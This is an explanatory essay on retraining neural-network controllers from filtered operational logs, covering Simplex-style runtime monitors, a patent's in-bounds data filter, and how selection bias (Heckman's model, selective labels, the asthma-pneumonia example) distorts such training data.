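# Retraining neural-network controllers on filtered operational data, and the risks of self-selected training data

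## How a deployed neural-network controller is monitored, logged and retrained

A neural-network controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine, such as a speed for a rover, a voltage for a motor, or a dose for an insulin pump. Engineers train the network before they install it. Once the machine is operating, it can record the network's inputs and outputs, and engineers can use those records to train the next version. Each input and the output the controller gave for it form a pair. A busy machine produces far more pairs than anyone wants to keep, so operators have to choose which to save. One rule, the in-bounds filter, saves a pair only if its output stayed within limits that the engineers set in advance. Whether training on these pairs improves a network depends a good deal on how the machine came to produce them.

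### One control step

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a neural network to drive a small rover down the corridors of their laboratory. About ten times a second, a laser scanner on the rover measures the distance to the surfaces around it. Software reduces each scan to the distances straight ahead, 45 degrees to the left and 45 degrees to the right. The network takes only these three distances as input, passes them through two layers of 100 artificial neurons, and outputs a forward speed and a rate of turn. A separate program checks this command and sends it to the motors. As the rover moves, its distances from the walls change, and the next scan starts the cycle again.

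Other machines run the same loop at different speeds. A pendulum that the same team balanced upright needed a new command every 4 milliseconds. The cooling system for Google's data centres described by DeepMind (2018) reads thousands of sensors every five minutes.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) models the motion of a machine controlled by a neural network as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). Here sₜ is the machine's state at step t (its position, speed and sensor readings), aₜ is the command, and f is the physics that determines the next state. The network, π, chooses the command from the current state, so aₜ = π(sₜ). Substituting this into the first equation gives sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)), which shows that the network's output affects its own next input.

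A controller's commands affect its next inputs, whereas a network that sorts photographs can mislabel one picture without changing the next. If a rover steers slightly too far left, its next scan shows the left wall closer. If its training included few scans like that, the next command may be even worse. Nesti and colleagues recorded a mild case when they doubled the speed that their network commanded. The rover still reached the end of the corridor, but it weaved and came close enough to the walls to trigger the automatic speed limits. They think this was probably because the network had never travelled that fast in training. Because commands also determine where the machine goes, a log of scans and commands covers the places where one controller took it, and another controller in the same corridor would have produced a different log.

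### Training from targets and training from rewards

In supervised training, engineers start with inputs xᵢ and a target output yᵢ for each one. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those targets. A common choice is the average squared error, L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (π_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where π_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for xᵢ, θ is its adjustable weights, and N is the number of examples. If the target speed is 0.5 m/s and the network gives 0.9, that example adds 0.16 to the sum. The training program calculates how the loss would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

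The targets are often the recorded commands of a human driver or another controller, and training on them is called behavioural cloning. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) uses a mobile robot whose main controller was trained this way. The loss measures only the distance from the target, so the network learns to reproduce a bad target as readily as a good one.

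Reinforcement learning trains a network without target outputs. The network issues a command, the machine or a simulator moves to a new state, and a formula computes a number called the reward. Training raises the expected sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the corridor rover, the reward at each step was the distance gained towards the goal minus 1, with 300 added for reaching the end and 100 subtracted for a collision. The 1 was subtracted to discourage the rover from avoiding collisions by standing still. The formula doesn't give the correct speed for any particular scan, so the network finds one by trial and error. Because this involves many errors, Nesti and colleagues trained the network in a simulator and then moved it to the real rover.

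An operating log cannot be used as it stands for either supervised or reinforcement learning. It records the controller's inputs and outputs, but has no independent record of what the outputs should have been. Supervised training needs a target output for each input. An expert can write the targets, another controller can compute them, or the network's own recorded outputs can be used as targets, in which case they are called self-labels. Reinforcement learning needs the recorded inputs and outputs, the state that followed each command, and a reward that a program can calculate from the recorded data.

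### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers generally cannot prove that a network of practical size will behave safely on every input. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that formal methods are limited in how many neurons they can handle or how many input dimensions they can vary. Engineers therefore usually add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each output while the machine is running. The simplest monitor compares the output with fixed bounds, such as a top speed, and counts any output outside them as a breach. The Simplex architecture also checks where the command would take the machine.

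The Simplex architecture predates the current interest in neural networks. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wanted to let factories and defence systems change their control software without stopping. They describe a line manager who refused a proven improvement because the last attempt to modify the code had brought the whole process down. In their demonstration, a computer balanced a pendulum, which stayed under control even when audience members put bugs of their choice into the control software.

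Lui Sha later explained the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting routine but not a fast one. They can run the fast one, quickly check whether its result is in order, and use the slow one if it is not. Physical control is harder, as Sha (2008) points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Engineers can still check whether the command leads to a state that a simple controller could handle. Simplex rejects a command that fails this test and gives any other "the benefit of doubt". A command that passes is therefore recoverable, but not necessarily correct.

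In the Simplex architecture, the neural network is the advanced controller, which normally runs the machine, and a separate baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls it fundamental to Simplex that the baseline need not be able to do the network's job. A rover's baseline may do little more than brake. At every step, a switching rule checks the network's command and selects which controller's command reaches the motors.

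The rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline can still keep the machine safe. Phan and colleagues define it as the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and in which every command from the baseline takes the machine to another state in R. A machine in R therefore stays safe for as long as the baseline is in charge. R excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time.

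### The switch, worked through for a rover

Phan and colleagues applied this to a rover that crosses a field of obstacles with 32 distance sensors around its rim. Its baseline controller first brakes as hard as it can. The stopping distance from speed v at maximum deceleration a is v²/(2a). The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a maximum deceleration of 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.64/3.2 = 0.2 m to stop from full speed. The designers also want it to stop at least 0.2 m short of any obstacle, and they allow another 0.01 m for anything that juts out between two sensor beams. At full speed, a state is therefore recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. At half speed, the rover needs only 0.05 m to brake, so 0.26 m is enough.

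The rule tests the rover's next state rather than its present one, because switching after the rover had crossed that line would be too late. Suppose the rover is heading at full speed for an obstacle 0.45 m away, a state from which it can still recover. If the network commands it to hold that speed, it will cover 0.08 m in the next tenth of a second and be 0.37 m from the obstacle, less than the 0.41 m it needs. The rule rejects the command and the baseline takes over. If the network commands it to brake hard instead, it will be 0.378 m away but will have slowed to 0.64 m/s. It needs only 0.338 m at that speed, so the rule accepts the command.

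Early versions of Simplex left the advanced controller switched off until an operator re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues return control to the advanced controller automatically, but only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. They use a separate threshold for this switch because a single threshold for switching in both directions would make the two controllers alternate every few steps.

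Nesti and colleagues left look-ahead prediction out of their pendulum system, where computing time was scarce. They justified this by saying that their estimate of the recoverable region was well inside the true one and that no failure had occurred in extensive experiments. On their rover, the safe controller intervenes in stages as an obstacle gets closer, capping the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopping the rover. With a monitor like this, the network's command can differ from the command sent to the motors at any step, and anyone who trains on a log that doesn't separate the two will be misled.

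Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, explain that approximation errors in the verification tend to make the certified region smaller than necessary, so the baseline can take over when the network is doing nothing dangerous. Such false alarms can lead users to turn the protection off. Hobbs and colleagues discuss the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in which the "advanced controller" is a human pilot. In May 2016 the system pulled a jet out of a dive after the student flying it had passed out. During its development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

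This arrangement suits retraining because the safety argument rests on the baseline and the switching rule. Hobbs and colleagues state that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, so installing a new network takes much less work. They also warn that the guarantee comes from a mathematical model of the machine and fails if the real machine departs far enough from it, and that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller even when it is monitored. The guarantee does not cover performance, so a retrained network could perform far worse than its predecessor while staying within the recoverable region.

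### Why operators retrain

The most common reason for retraining is that operating conditions differ from those in training. Bensalem and colleagues point out that engineers use learned components largely where the environment is open and changing, as in city driving, and that the data may shift after deployment. Sensors also drift and motors wear, and Sha and colleagues list variation in sensors, actuators and the controlled equipment among the things a controller must withstand. With medical devices, the mismatch can exist from the first day. Phan and colleagues mention insulin controllers whose training assumed body parameters that don't match the actual patient's.

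A machine with many sensors has too many possible states for initial training to cover thoroughly. Phan and colleagues argue that retraining in operation focuses training on the states the machine actually visits. This is an advantage, but a state that the machine visits once a year will hardly appear in the data, however much it matters.

### Why logs get thinned

The pendulum of Nesti and colleagues produces more data than its logging link can carry. Its two position sensors each take 16,000 readings a second. The controller issues 250 commands a second, and the logging program sends 100 status reports a second over a serial line rated at 115,200 baud. With the usual encoding, such a line carries about 11,500 bytes a second. The raw sensor readings alone, at two bytes each, would need more than five times that. Even a laboratory pendulum with four state variables therefore loses most of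 its raw data before any deliberate filtering, and the problem is far worse for a car with several cameras.

Storage also limits how much training data is kept. Phan and colleagues' rover keeps at most one million training samples, and new samples gradually replace old ones. At ten steps a second, a million samples is about 28 hours of driving.

Labelling is often the tightest constraint. A controller that takes ten steps a second produces 36,000 pairs an hour, and a person who must decide what the right command would have been can label only a tiny fraction of them. Operators may also want, or be required, to keep less data for privacy reasons, because a vehicle's street cameras film passers-by and an insulin pump's log is a medical record. These are all reasons to save fewer pairs, but they don't determine which pairs to save. A random sample would reduce storage as much as any other sample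 of the same size.

### Retraining on the machine or at a central site

Retraining can happen on the machine itself. In Phan and colleagues' scheme, the network's weights are updated slightly at each time step while the baseline controller is in control, and the updated network may take over again moments later. The data can stay on the machine, and the network adapts to that particular machine. But the on-board computer is small, nobody is there to write training targets, and there is little time to test the new weights before the network uses them to control the machine.

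The alternative is to send logs to a central site, where engineers can pool records from many machines, pay people to label some of them, train on large computers and test the result before releasing it. A round, meaning one cycle of deployment, data saving and retraining, may take weeks at a central site. The training program can also use only the data left after thinning. If the machine discarded a pair to save bandwidth, engineers at the central site cannot recover it.

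Google's cooling system already had the data connection for this, because its networks run in the cloud and the local control system checks their commands before carrying them out. But Google was slow to hand over control. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the earlier version only made recommendations, and the data-centre managers decided whether to follow them.

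Engineers can also test a new network without letting it control the machine, a method now called shadow mode. Sha and colleagues included this in their 1995 upgrade procedure. The new component receives live inputs and computes outputs, which the system monitors but does not use, and it takes over only after those outputs have settled. Shadow mode also produces input-output pairs, but the inputs result from the actions of the controller in charge rather than those of the new network.

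## Saving only in-bounds pairs: the scheme and the case for it

US patent 10,254,760, *Self-correcting controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks* (Abeloe, 2019), describes one published version of the in-bounds filter. Kenneth Abeloe applied for the patent in June 2018, and the US patent office granted it to Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries in April 2019. Abeloe writes that an ordinary neural network, once trained, has no effective way to recognise or correct a wrong output. He proposes a separate component that checks the network's outputs, blocks the unacceptable ones and retrains the network on the machine itself.

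### The supervising controller

Abeloe calls this component the apex controller. It acts as a runtime monitor and also manages the data. A trigger detector compares each output with preset conditions. A data filter chooses which pairs to save, and a database stores them along with earlier versions of the network's weights. A network manager retrains the network or restores an earlier set of weights.

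In the version Abeloe prefers, nothing on the machine can alter this supervising controller after installation, although the manufacturer still can. Engineers could build it into a chip. He wants it fixed partly to keep viruses out and partly to give the machine something reliable to restart from when the network goes wrong. The check may itself be a neural network. A later patent in the same family, *Controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks* (Abeloe, 2020), includes a version in which nobody can retrain that second network. A fixed check also applies the same standard to every new version of the network it supervises.

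The 2019 patent divides possible outputs into three regions. An output in region A is within bounds, and the machine acts on it. An output in region B is out of bounds but harmless, so the supervising controller discards it and the machine keeps running. An output in region C could damage the machine or hurt someone nearby, so the supervising controller shuts the machine down or tells the user to switch to manual. The in-bounds filter doesn't save outputs in B or C, because both are breaches.

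In one of Abeloe's examples, a network controls an oven's heating using readings from thermometers that measure the air inside and a probe that measures the food. The supervising controller checks that the network's output falls in a range that keeps the oven from overheating. In another example, a network trained on forbidden words, such as curses and slurs, checks the output of a speech generator, and any forbidden words in it never reach the loudspeaker.

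The patent uses "bounds" broadly. Abeloe also counts an oven turning on between 1 and 6 a.m. as a trigger, as well as a driverless car commanding a lane change after a proximity warning. Another possible rule discards any output in which the network's confidence is below 60%. These checks differ a lot in what they can catch. The lane-change rule considers the situation as well as the command, while the oven's temperature range passes any temperature below the limit, whatever is in the oven.

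The patent also includes a backup network. It has the same structure and training as the first, unlike the baseline controller in the Simplex architecture, and it runs on the same inputs and takes over after a breach. The two networks give identical outputs for the same input, so if the first breached because of something it had learned, the backup would breach too. The backup is useful when a virus or a fault has corrupted one copy, and Abeloe describes running the two on separate virtual machines for that reason.

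### A breach starts the retraining, but the breach is not in the data

A patent's claims are the numbered statements that define what its owner can stop others from making. Claim 1 covers a supervising controller that retrains the network on a "second training data set" when an output goes out of bounds. Claim 3 adds a database that saves an input and its output only if the output stays in bounds, and the second training set is built from these saved pairs. Under the two claims together, an out-of-bounds output triggers retraining that uses only in-bounds examples from the network's own operation.

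Suppose an oven has an upper limit of 250 °C and its network commands 300 °C. The trigger detector rejects the command and the backup network takes over. The network manager takes the first network out of service, trains it on the saved pairs from the database, and returns it to service after testing it against the same bounds. Those pairs include neither the 300 °C command nor the sensor readings that led to it, so the training data don't indicate that the command was wrong or what the right one would have been.

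Retraining might still fix the fault. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so if the database holds many good pairs from nearly the same conditions, training on them may move the faulty output towards a sensible value. If the fault occurred in conditions that the database hardly covers, any improvement would be due to chance.

Other patents in the family describe the retraining data differently. Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries' *Controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks*, granted in June 2019, includes a claim for retraining the network with the input that led to the rejected output. That puts the failure back into the training, but the claim doesn't provide the correct output that supervised training needs for that input. The main claim of the 2020 patent requires only that the retraining data differ from the data the engineers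 first used.

The 2019 patent also describes retraining on a schedule, such as every day, week or month, provided that nothing triggered the detector during that period. The latest period then contains no failures to leave out, because any failure would have prevented the retraining.

### Five ways of choosing pairs

The in-bounds filter is one of five rules that Abeloe lists for the data filter, and they select for quite different things.

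Statistical sampling draws from all the input-output pairs, whether or not the output was right, using Gibbs sampling or another Monte Carlo method (techniques that approximate a distribution by random draws). If it works as intended, the sample contains right outputs, wrong outputs and breaches in roughly the proportions in which they occurred.

A trained selector is another neural network, which engineers train at a central site and then fix in place on the machine. Abeloe doesn't specify what it should select for. The selector could favour rare situations, uncertain outputs, or the same in-bounds pairs a much simpler rule would find.

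The similarity filter compares each new pair with the pairs already saved from the same network and keeps it if it is close enough, for example within two standard deviations of the stored data. Because the filter tests only familiarity, it will keep a wrong output that resembles earlier wrong outputs and may reject a correct response to something new. Over several rounds, it can also narrow the range of the stored data.

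The in-bounds filter saves any pair whose output passed the check, including pairs from very unusual situations, which the similarity filter would reject.

Under the user-approval rule, the system saves a pair when the user confirms, by speaking, gesturing or typing, that it did the right thing. In Abeloe's example, a user asks a personal assistant for a book by a certain author, the assistant finds it, the user says "a good job", and the system stores the request and the response as training data. Of the five rules, only this one is certain to draw on somebody's knowledge of whether the task succeeded. It also takes the most effort from users, who have to notice mistakes and respond. In a version for reinforcement learning, the user can also say "wrong result", which the system stores as a penalty, so failures are recorded too.

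Abeloe makes all of these rules optional. The database can save every pair, and the retraining can combine the new pairs with the original training data, which he calls the foundation data set. The network manager can continue from the network's current weights or retrain it from scratch on both sets. An operator could therefore follow most of the patent without using the in-bounds filter, so an objection to the filter doesn't apply to much of the patent.

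### The reason given, and the missing experiment

The one reason Abeloe gives for saving only in-bounds pairs is that retraining "can be more efficiently conducted" because the new training data are within the bounds. He says this three times in almost the same words but doesn't define efficiency or quantify it. He might mean that there is less data to store and process, or that the network learns more from each pair because the bad ones are gone.

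He argues at greater length for retraining on the machine rather than at a central site. He says this allows local adaptation, protects privacy, avoids waiting for the next global data set when a machine encounters something new, and avoids the exposure to attack that comes with remote updates. These are sensible reasons to retrain locally, but they would apply equally to a machine that saved all its pairs or a random sample of them, so they don't support the in-bounds filter in particular.

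The patent reports no experiment. It ends with a sample Java program that has comments such as "Do training here" in place of the training code. The function that should detect a trigger always returns "false". If a developer wrote a working one, the program would stop at the first trigger. The program has no code for filtering data or retraining on saved pairs.

This is normal for a patent. According to guidance from the USPTO, the US patent office, the legal test is whether a skilled person could make and use the invention from the description without "undue experimentation". The USPTO's *Working and Prophetic Examples* (2022) says that an applicant need not have built the invention before filing, and that examples may rest on predicted results but should then be written in the present or future tense. Abeloe describes his oven and speech generator in the present tense, with frequent use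 of "can" and "may". The patent shows that he described the scheme in 2018, but not that anyone built it or that a network retrained this way got better.

### A thousand decisions

To illustrate the filter's effect, suppose a network makes 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are right, 60 are wrong but within bounds, and 40 breach the bounds. The example assumes for now that no right decision breaches them.

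| | Decisions | Saved by the in-bounds filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong but in bounds | 60 | 60 |
| Breach | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 |

In the full log, 100 of the 1,000 pairs (10%) are wrong. The filter removes the 40 wrong pairs that the monitor identified and saves the other 960. The saved set is cleaner, with an error rate of 6.25%, but it still contains the network's other 60 mistakes, which the monitor missed.

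For the oven, one of the 60 might be a command for 230 °C when the dish needed 180 °C. The dinner burned, but the filter saved the pair because 230 °C is below the limit. When the network manager uses that pair for retraining, 230 °C becomes a target just like the 900 correct ones.

If by efficiency Abeloe means a smaller data set, the filter achieves very little, because it removes only 4% of the pairs, far too few to help a machine whose logging link is as narrow as the pendulum's. The filter removes less as the network gets better at staying in bounds, and it would remove nothing if the network never went out of bounds. An operator short of storage would need a second rule, such as keeping one in-bounds pair in ten.

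The other meaning of efficiency, that a network learns more from cleaner data, holds up better. Suppose no right decision breaches the bounds, and let c be the share of decisions that are right, w the share that are wrong but in bounds, and b the share that breach, so that c + w + b = 1. The error rate is w/(c + w) in the saved set and w + b in the full log. The saved set's rate is always lower if neither b nor c is zero. The filter therefore gives a better set of targets if the only alternative is to train on the whole log with the network's own outputs as targets.

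That result depends on the monitor never rejecting a right decision, but real monitors do raise such false alarms. Suppose the bounds are tight enough to reject 400 of the 900 right decisions but still miss the same 60 wrong ones. The filter then discards nearly half of the right decisions and saves 560 pairs, of which 10.7% are wrong, a slightly higher share than in the unfiltered log.

### Four premises

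Abeloe doesn't set out a formal argument for the filter. An operator who uses it as the sole source of new training data, round after round, relies on four premises:

1. Outputs that stay within bounds are worth imitating.
2. A network improves when it trains on them.
3. Discarding the breaches costs nothing.
4. What holds for one round of retraining holds for many.

Each has something to be said for it.

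The best reason to think that in-bounds outputs are worth imitating is that engineers set the bounds using what they know about the machine, and the network cannot change them. Abeloe describes bounds as expressing the "competence range" for which engineers built and trained the network. If he is right, an output inside the range comes from a network doing what it is good at, and an output outside it suggests that the network is not. In the example, passing the check raises the chance that a decision is right from 90% to 93.75%, and the operator gets 960 training targets without paying anyone to label them. The strength of this evidence depends on the bounds. Passing a rule that tests whether a lane change is safe in the present traffic is strong evidence that the command is good, while passing a rule that an oven must stay below 250 °C is very weak evidence.

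The best support for the second premise, that the network gains from training on these pairs, is that the inputs come from the machine's actual surroundings. Phan and colleagues see this as the advantage of retraining during operation. Abeloe's assistant, for instance, could adapt to its owner's accent. Abeloe (2021), in *Adaptive and interchangeable neural networks utilizing predicting information*, goes further and claims that a network performs best in a given setting, such as a certain place or kind of weather, if its training data came from that setting. He warns that networks can lose accuracy when engineers train them on too many settings at once. But he proposes a different solution, in which the system stores a separate set of weights for each setting and switches between them.

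Local inputs alone don't explain how a network could learn from outputs it already produces. The 2019 patent offers two possible answers. One is to add many slightly altered copies of a saved pair. If the input varies a little while the output stays the same, the network can learn to keep the oven's heating steady when a thermometer reading flickers, which it may not have done before. The other is to mix the saved pairs with new training material. A network trained only on new material can lose what it knew before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and examples of its earlier good work can help it keep that skill. Both ideas are plausible, but the second only protects an existing skill, so any new skill has to come from another source.

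The case for discarding breaches is that a breach record contains only an input and a wrong output. Training the network on the 300 °C command as a target would make the oven worse. Somebody would have to work out the right command to make the record a useful example, and a household oven has nobody to do that. The runtime monitor blocks the bad command each time it recurs, so on this view the network's weakness in those situations causes some interruptions but does not make the oven less safe.

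This shows that the rejected *output* is useless as a training target. The input may still be useful, because it marks a situation that the network handles badly, and an expert or another controller might be able to supply the right answer later. Reinforcement learning can also use the bad output by penalising it, as the "wrong result" command does in Abeloe's own assistant. Discarding breaches therefore loses nothing only if the operator has no other way to use them.

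The argument for repeating the process works like mathematical induction. If one round leaves the network at least as good as before, that network can produce the data for the next round, and so on. The fixed supervising controller makes this more believable, since the network cannot gradually loosen the standard its outputs must meet. Abeloe also provides two ways to limit the damage from a bad round. The operator can restore the old weights, and can mix the original training data into every round to keep the network from drifting too far from where it started.

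But the induction works only if the premises also hold for each new network and the data it produces. Suppose a round of retraining reduces the breaches in the next 1,000 decisions from 40 to 20. If the other 20 decisions are now right, the filter saves 980 pairs, of which 60 (6.1%) are wrong. If they are still wrong but have moved inside the bounds, it also saves 980 pairs, but 80 (8.2%) are wrong. The supervising controller would record the same fall in breaches in both cases, so an operator with only its records could not tell which had happened.

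## Selection bias: what the saved data leave out

The third premise, that discarding breaches does no harm, does not hold because a network learns from the saved set as a whole, and deleting some pairs changes what the remaining ones represent. The resulting error is selection bias, which economists had been studying for more than forty years when Abeloe filed his patent.

Selection can act on the input, the target or the outcome. When it acts on the input, the situation determines whether a pair is saved, so some situations become rare in the data. When it acts on the target, the value the network is supposed to learn determines whether the pair is saved, which distorts the fitted relation between inputs and targets. When it acts on the outcome, the log has results only for decisions a person or a check accepted.

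### Which situations remain

Suppose a controller meets input x with frequency d(x), and its output for x passes the check with probability Z(x), the acceptance rate. The share of all steps that have input x and also end up in the saved set is d(x)Z(x). Dividing by the share of all steps that the filter saves gives the distribution of saved inputs:

p_saved(x) = d(x)Z(x) / Σ d(x′)Z(x′)

The sum is over all inputs x′, so it does not depend on x, and the saved distribution is proportional to d(x)Z(x). An input keeps its share of the data only if its acceptance rate equals the average. Inputs that the controller handles worse than average, as measured by the check, make up a smaller share of the data after filtering.

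Here is the formula applied to a rover with invented numbers:

| Situation | Share of driving, d | Acceptance rate, Z | d × Z | Share of saved data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 90% | 0.99 | 0.891 | 92.1% |
| Doorway | 8% | 0.90 | 0.072 | 7.4% |
| Tight corner | 2% | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

The filter saves 96.7% of all pairs, but the share from tight corners falls from one in 50 to about one in 240. An operator who looks only at the total would miss this drop. Because the training loss is an average over the saved pairs, a mistake of a given size in a tight corner now counts about a fifth as much as it would have in the full log. The same pattern could have gone unnoticed in the 1,000-decision example, where the filter removed only 4% of the pairs.

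For a single input, Z(x) is often either 0 or 1. A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same scan, and a check that uses only the scan and the output then gives the same result. The rates in the table fall between 0 and 1 because each row groups many different scans. So the one tight corner in five that passes the filter is probably wider than the ones the filter drops.

An operator has to know roughly what d(x) looks like to notice such a gap. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from the car and telecommunications industries, and several had no clear standard for this. One asked how much of the data should come from each of darkness, rain and snow. They concluded that runtime monitors can collect extra training data, but that engineers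 have trouble finding the data points they need without a measure of variety. An in-bounds filter makes this harder because it deletes the records that would show where the gap is.

### When the cut falls on the target

Selecting examples by their target values can give the wrong answer even in situations that remain well represented. Suppose the targets average 2x, but each is 2 above or 2 below that value with equal probability. For x = 1 the targets are 0 and 4, for x = 2 they are 2 and 6, and for x = 3 they are 4 and 8. A least-squares line fitted to all six points has a slope of 2.

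A rule that saves only targets of at most 6 drops one point, the 8 at x = 3. The remaining five points have a mean x of 1.8 and a mean target of 3.2. The products of the deviations from those means sum to 3.2, and the squared deviations in x sum to 2.8, so the new line's slope is 3.2/2.8, or about 1.14. The line gives 4.57 at x = 3, where the correct average is 6. It also gives 3.43 instead of 4 at x = 2, although the rule dropped nothing there.

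More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because even a million points would be missing the same sixth. A model flexible enough to fit each x separately would get x = 1 and x = 2 right, but at x = 3 it would still learn 4, because only the low target is left in the data.

Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, describe the same effect in data on education and income. Some American experiments in the 1970s enrolled only families below a set income. In the paper's example, a researcher uses only people earning under $15,000 to estimate how much schooling raises pay. At every level of schooling, the ceiling removes the people who earn unusually well for that level. It removes more of them at the higher levels, where pay is closer to the ceiling, so schooling appears to matter less than it does. With several inputs, the bias can go in either direction.

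The distortion occurs only when targets vary for reasons other than the recorded input, as human commands do. If several people drove a rover and the operator saved only the commands below some speed, the saved commands would understate how fast people drive in open space.

A deterministic network gives exactly one output for each input, so filtering its outputs amounts to selecting on the input. Suppose a network outputs exactly 2x for x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. A filter that drops outputs above 6 removes x = 4 and leaves three points on a line with a slope of 2. The saved pairs describe the network's behaviour accurately at those three inputs but don't cover x = 4. This is what usually happens when an in-bounds filter saves a network's own outputs as training labels. If the controller adds random variation to its commands, or the log mixes commands from different drivers, the same input can have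 several outputs. The filter may then keep some of them and drop others, which is selection on the target.

### Heckman's model of selection

The standard statistical treatment comes from the economist James Heckman, who wanted to estimate what determines women's wages when the data included wages only for women with jobs. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper whose final version appeared in *Econometrica* in 1979, treats the missing wages as a missing variable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), published when the two shared the economics prize, gives the model as two equations:

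w = x₁β₁ + ε₁

e* = x₂β₂ + ε₂

The first gives a woman's wage w, and the second gives her propensity to work e*. Researchers see w only if e* is at least zero. The x's are recorded characteristics such as age and education, the β's are their effects, and the ε's stand for everything unrecorded. If the same unrecorded advantages make a woman both better paid and more likely to work, ε₁ and ε₂ are positively correlated. The women in the wage data then have an above-average ε₁, and their average wage is

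x₁β₁ + ρσ₁λ, with λ = φ(z)/Φ(z) and z = x₂β₂/σ₂.

The formula assumes that the two ε's are jointly normal, with correlation ρ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The functions φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, and Φ(z) is the probability that a woman with those characteristics works. The value of λ is about 0.05 when that probability is 98%, 0.8 when it is 50%, and 1.5 when it is 16%, so the correction is largest for the kinds of people least likely to appear in the data.

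An ordinary regression leaves out the λ term, so its effect shows up in the coefficients of the recorded characteristics correlated with it. Education raises both wages and the chance of working. Women with little schooling who have jobs tend to have other advantages, which narrows the observed pay gap between them and educated women, so the regression underestimates how much education raises wages. Heckman also points out that having children can appear to affect wages when it affects only whether a woman works.

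Heckman's remedy has two steps. A researcher first estimates each woman's probability of working from the records of all the women, including those without jobs, then computes λ for each working woman and adds it to the wage regression as a variable. Winship and Mare caution that the results can be sensitive to assumptions about how the selection happened. The bias isn't always large. In Heckman's data, on American women aged 30 to 44, it mattered for estimates of working hours, but he found little sign of it for hourly wages.

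The first step of Heckman's correction needs the characteristics of the people whose wages are missing. Heckman calls a sample censored if a researcher can estimate the probability of selection from the data, and truncated if not. An in-bounds filter that deletes a breach's input along with its output produces a truncated sample. The operator then cannot estimate Z(x) from the saved data, and so cannot make this correction or others that depend on it. Saving the breaches' inputs, even without their outputs, would prevent this and would take little space if breaches are rare.

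Selection bias also occurs when engineers choose the bounds deliberately. Heckman observes that when researchers analyse only families that stayed together throughout a study, this rule biases the results in the same way as people selecting themselves.

### Results that exist only for accepted decisions

When a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) use this case to show why records of past decisions are a poor test of a program meant to improve on them. The records include results only for the defendants judges released, and judges don't release people at random.

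Suppose 200 defendants have identical written records, but 100 of them have relatives in the courtroom, which the judge can see and the record doesn't mention. If released, 10% of the defendants with relatives present would fail to return, compared with 50% of the others. The judge releases 90 defendants with relatives present and 10 without. Nine of the 90 and five of the 10 fail to return, for a combined rate of 14%. A program trained on the written records of the released defendants predicts a 14% risk for everyone with that record, and it looks accurate when engineers test it on people the judge released. If a court then used it to release all 200, 60 of them, or 30%, would fail to return.

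Recording everything the judge saw would help, but it is not always enough. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection bias often fail in this setting even when the record is complete. These corrections need at least a few released defendants of every kind, and if judges agree that a certain kind of defendant should stay in jail, there may be none.

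A runtime monitor with fixed bounds blocks every command outside them, and a blocked command is never carried out, so the log has no result for it. If the monitor blocked an oven's command for 300 °C, the log cannot show whether the food would have burned or the monitor had raised a false alarm. An operator therefore cannot learn from the log that the bounds are too tight. Engineers can sometimes calculate the missing result. They can use a rover's speed and stopping distance to work out whether it would have hit a wall, but for a blocked dose of insulin they would need a good model of the patient.

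Researchers are still studying this problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) identifies the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data from the decision system it is meant to improve. Retraining a controller on its own log is circular in the same way.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues reanalyzed one of the project's data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. In the original project, a program that learned simple rules had produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

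The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The data therefore contained hardly any outcomes for asthma patients who didn't get intensive treatment.

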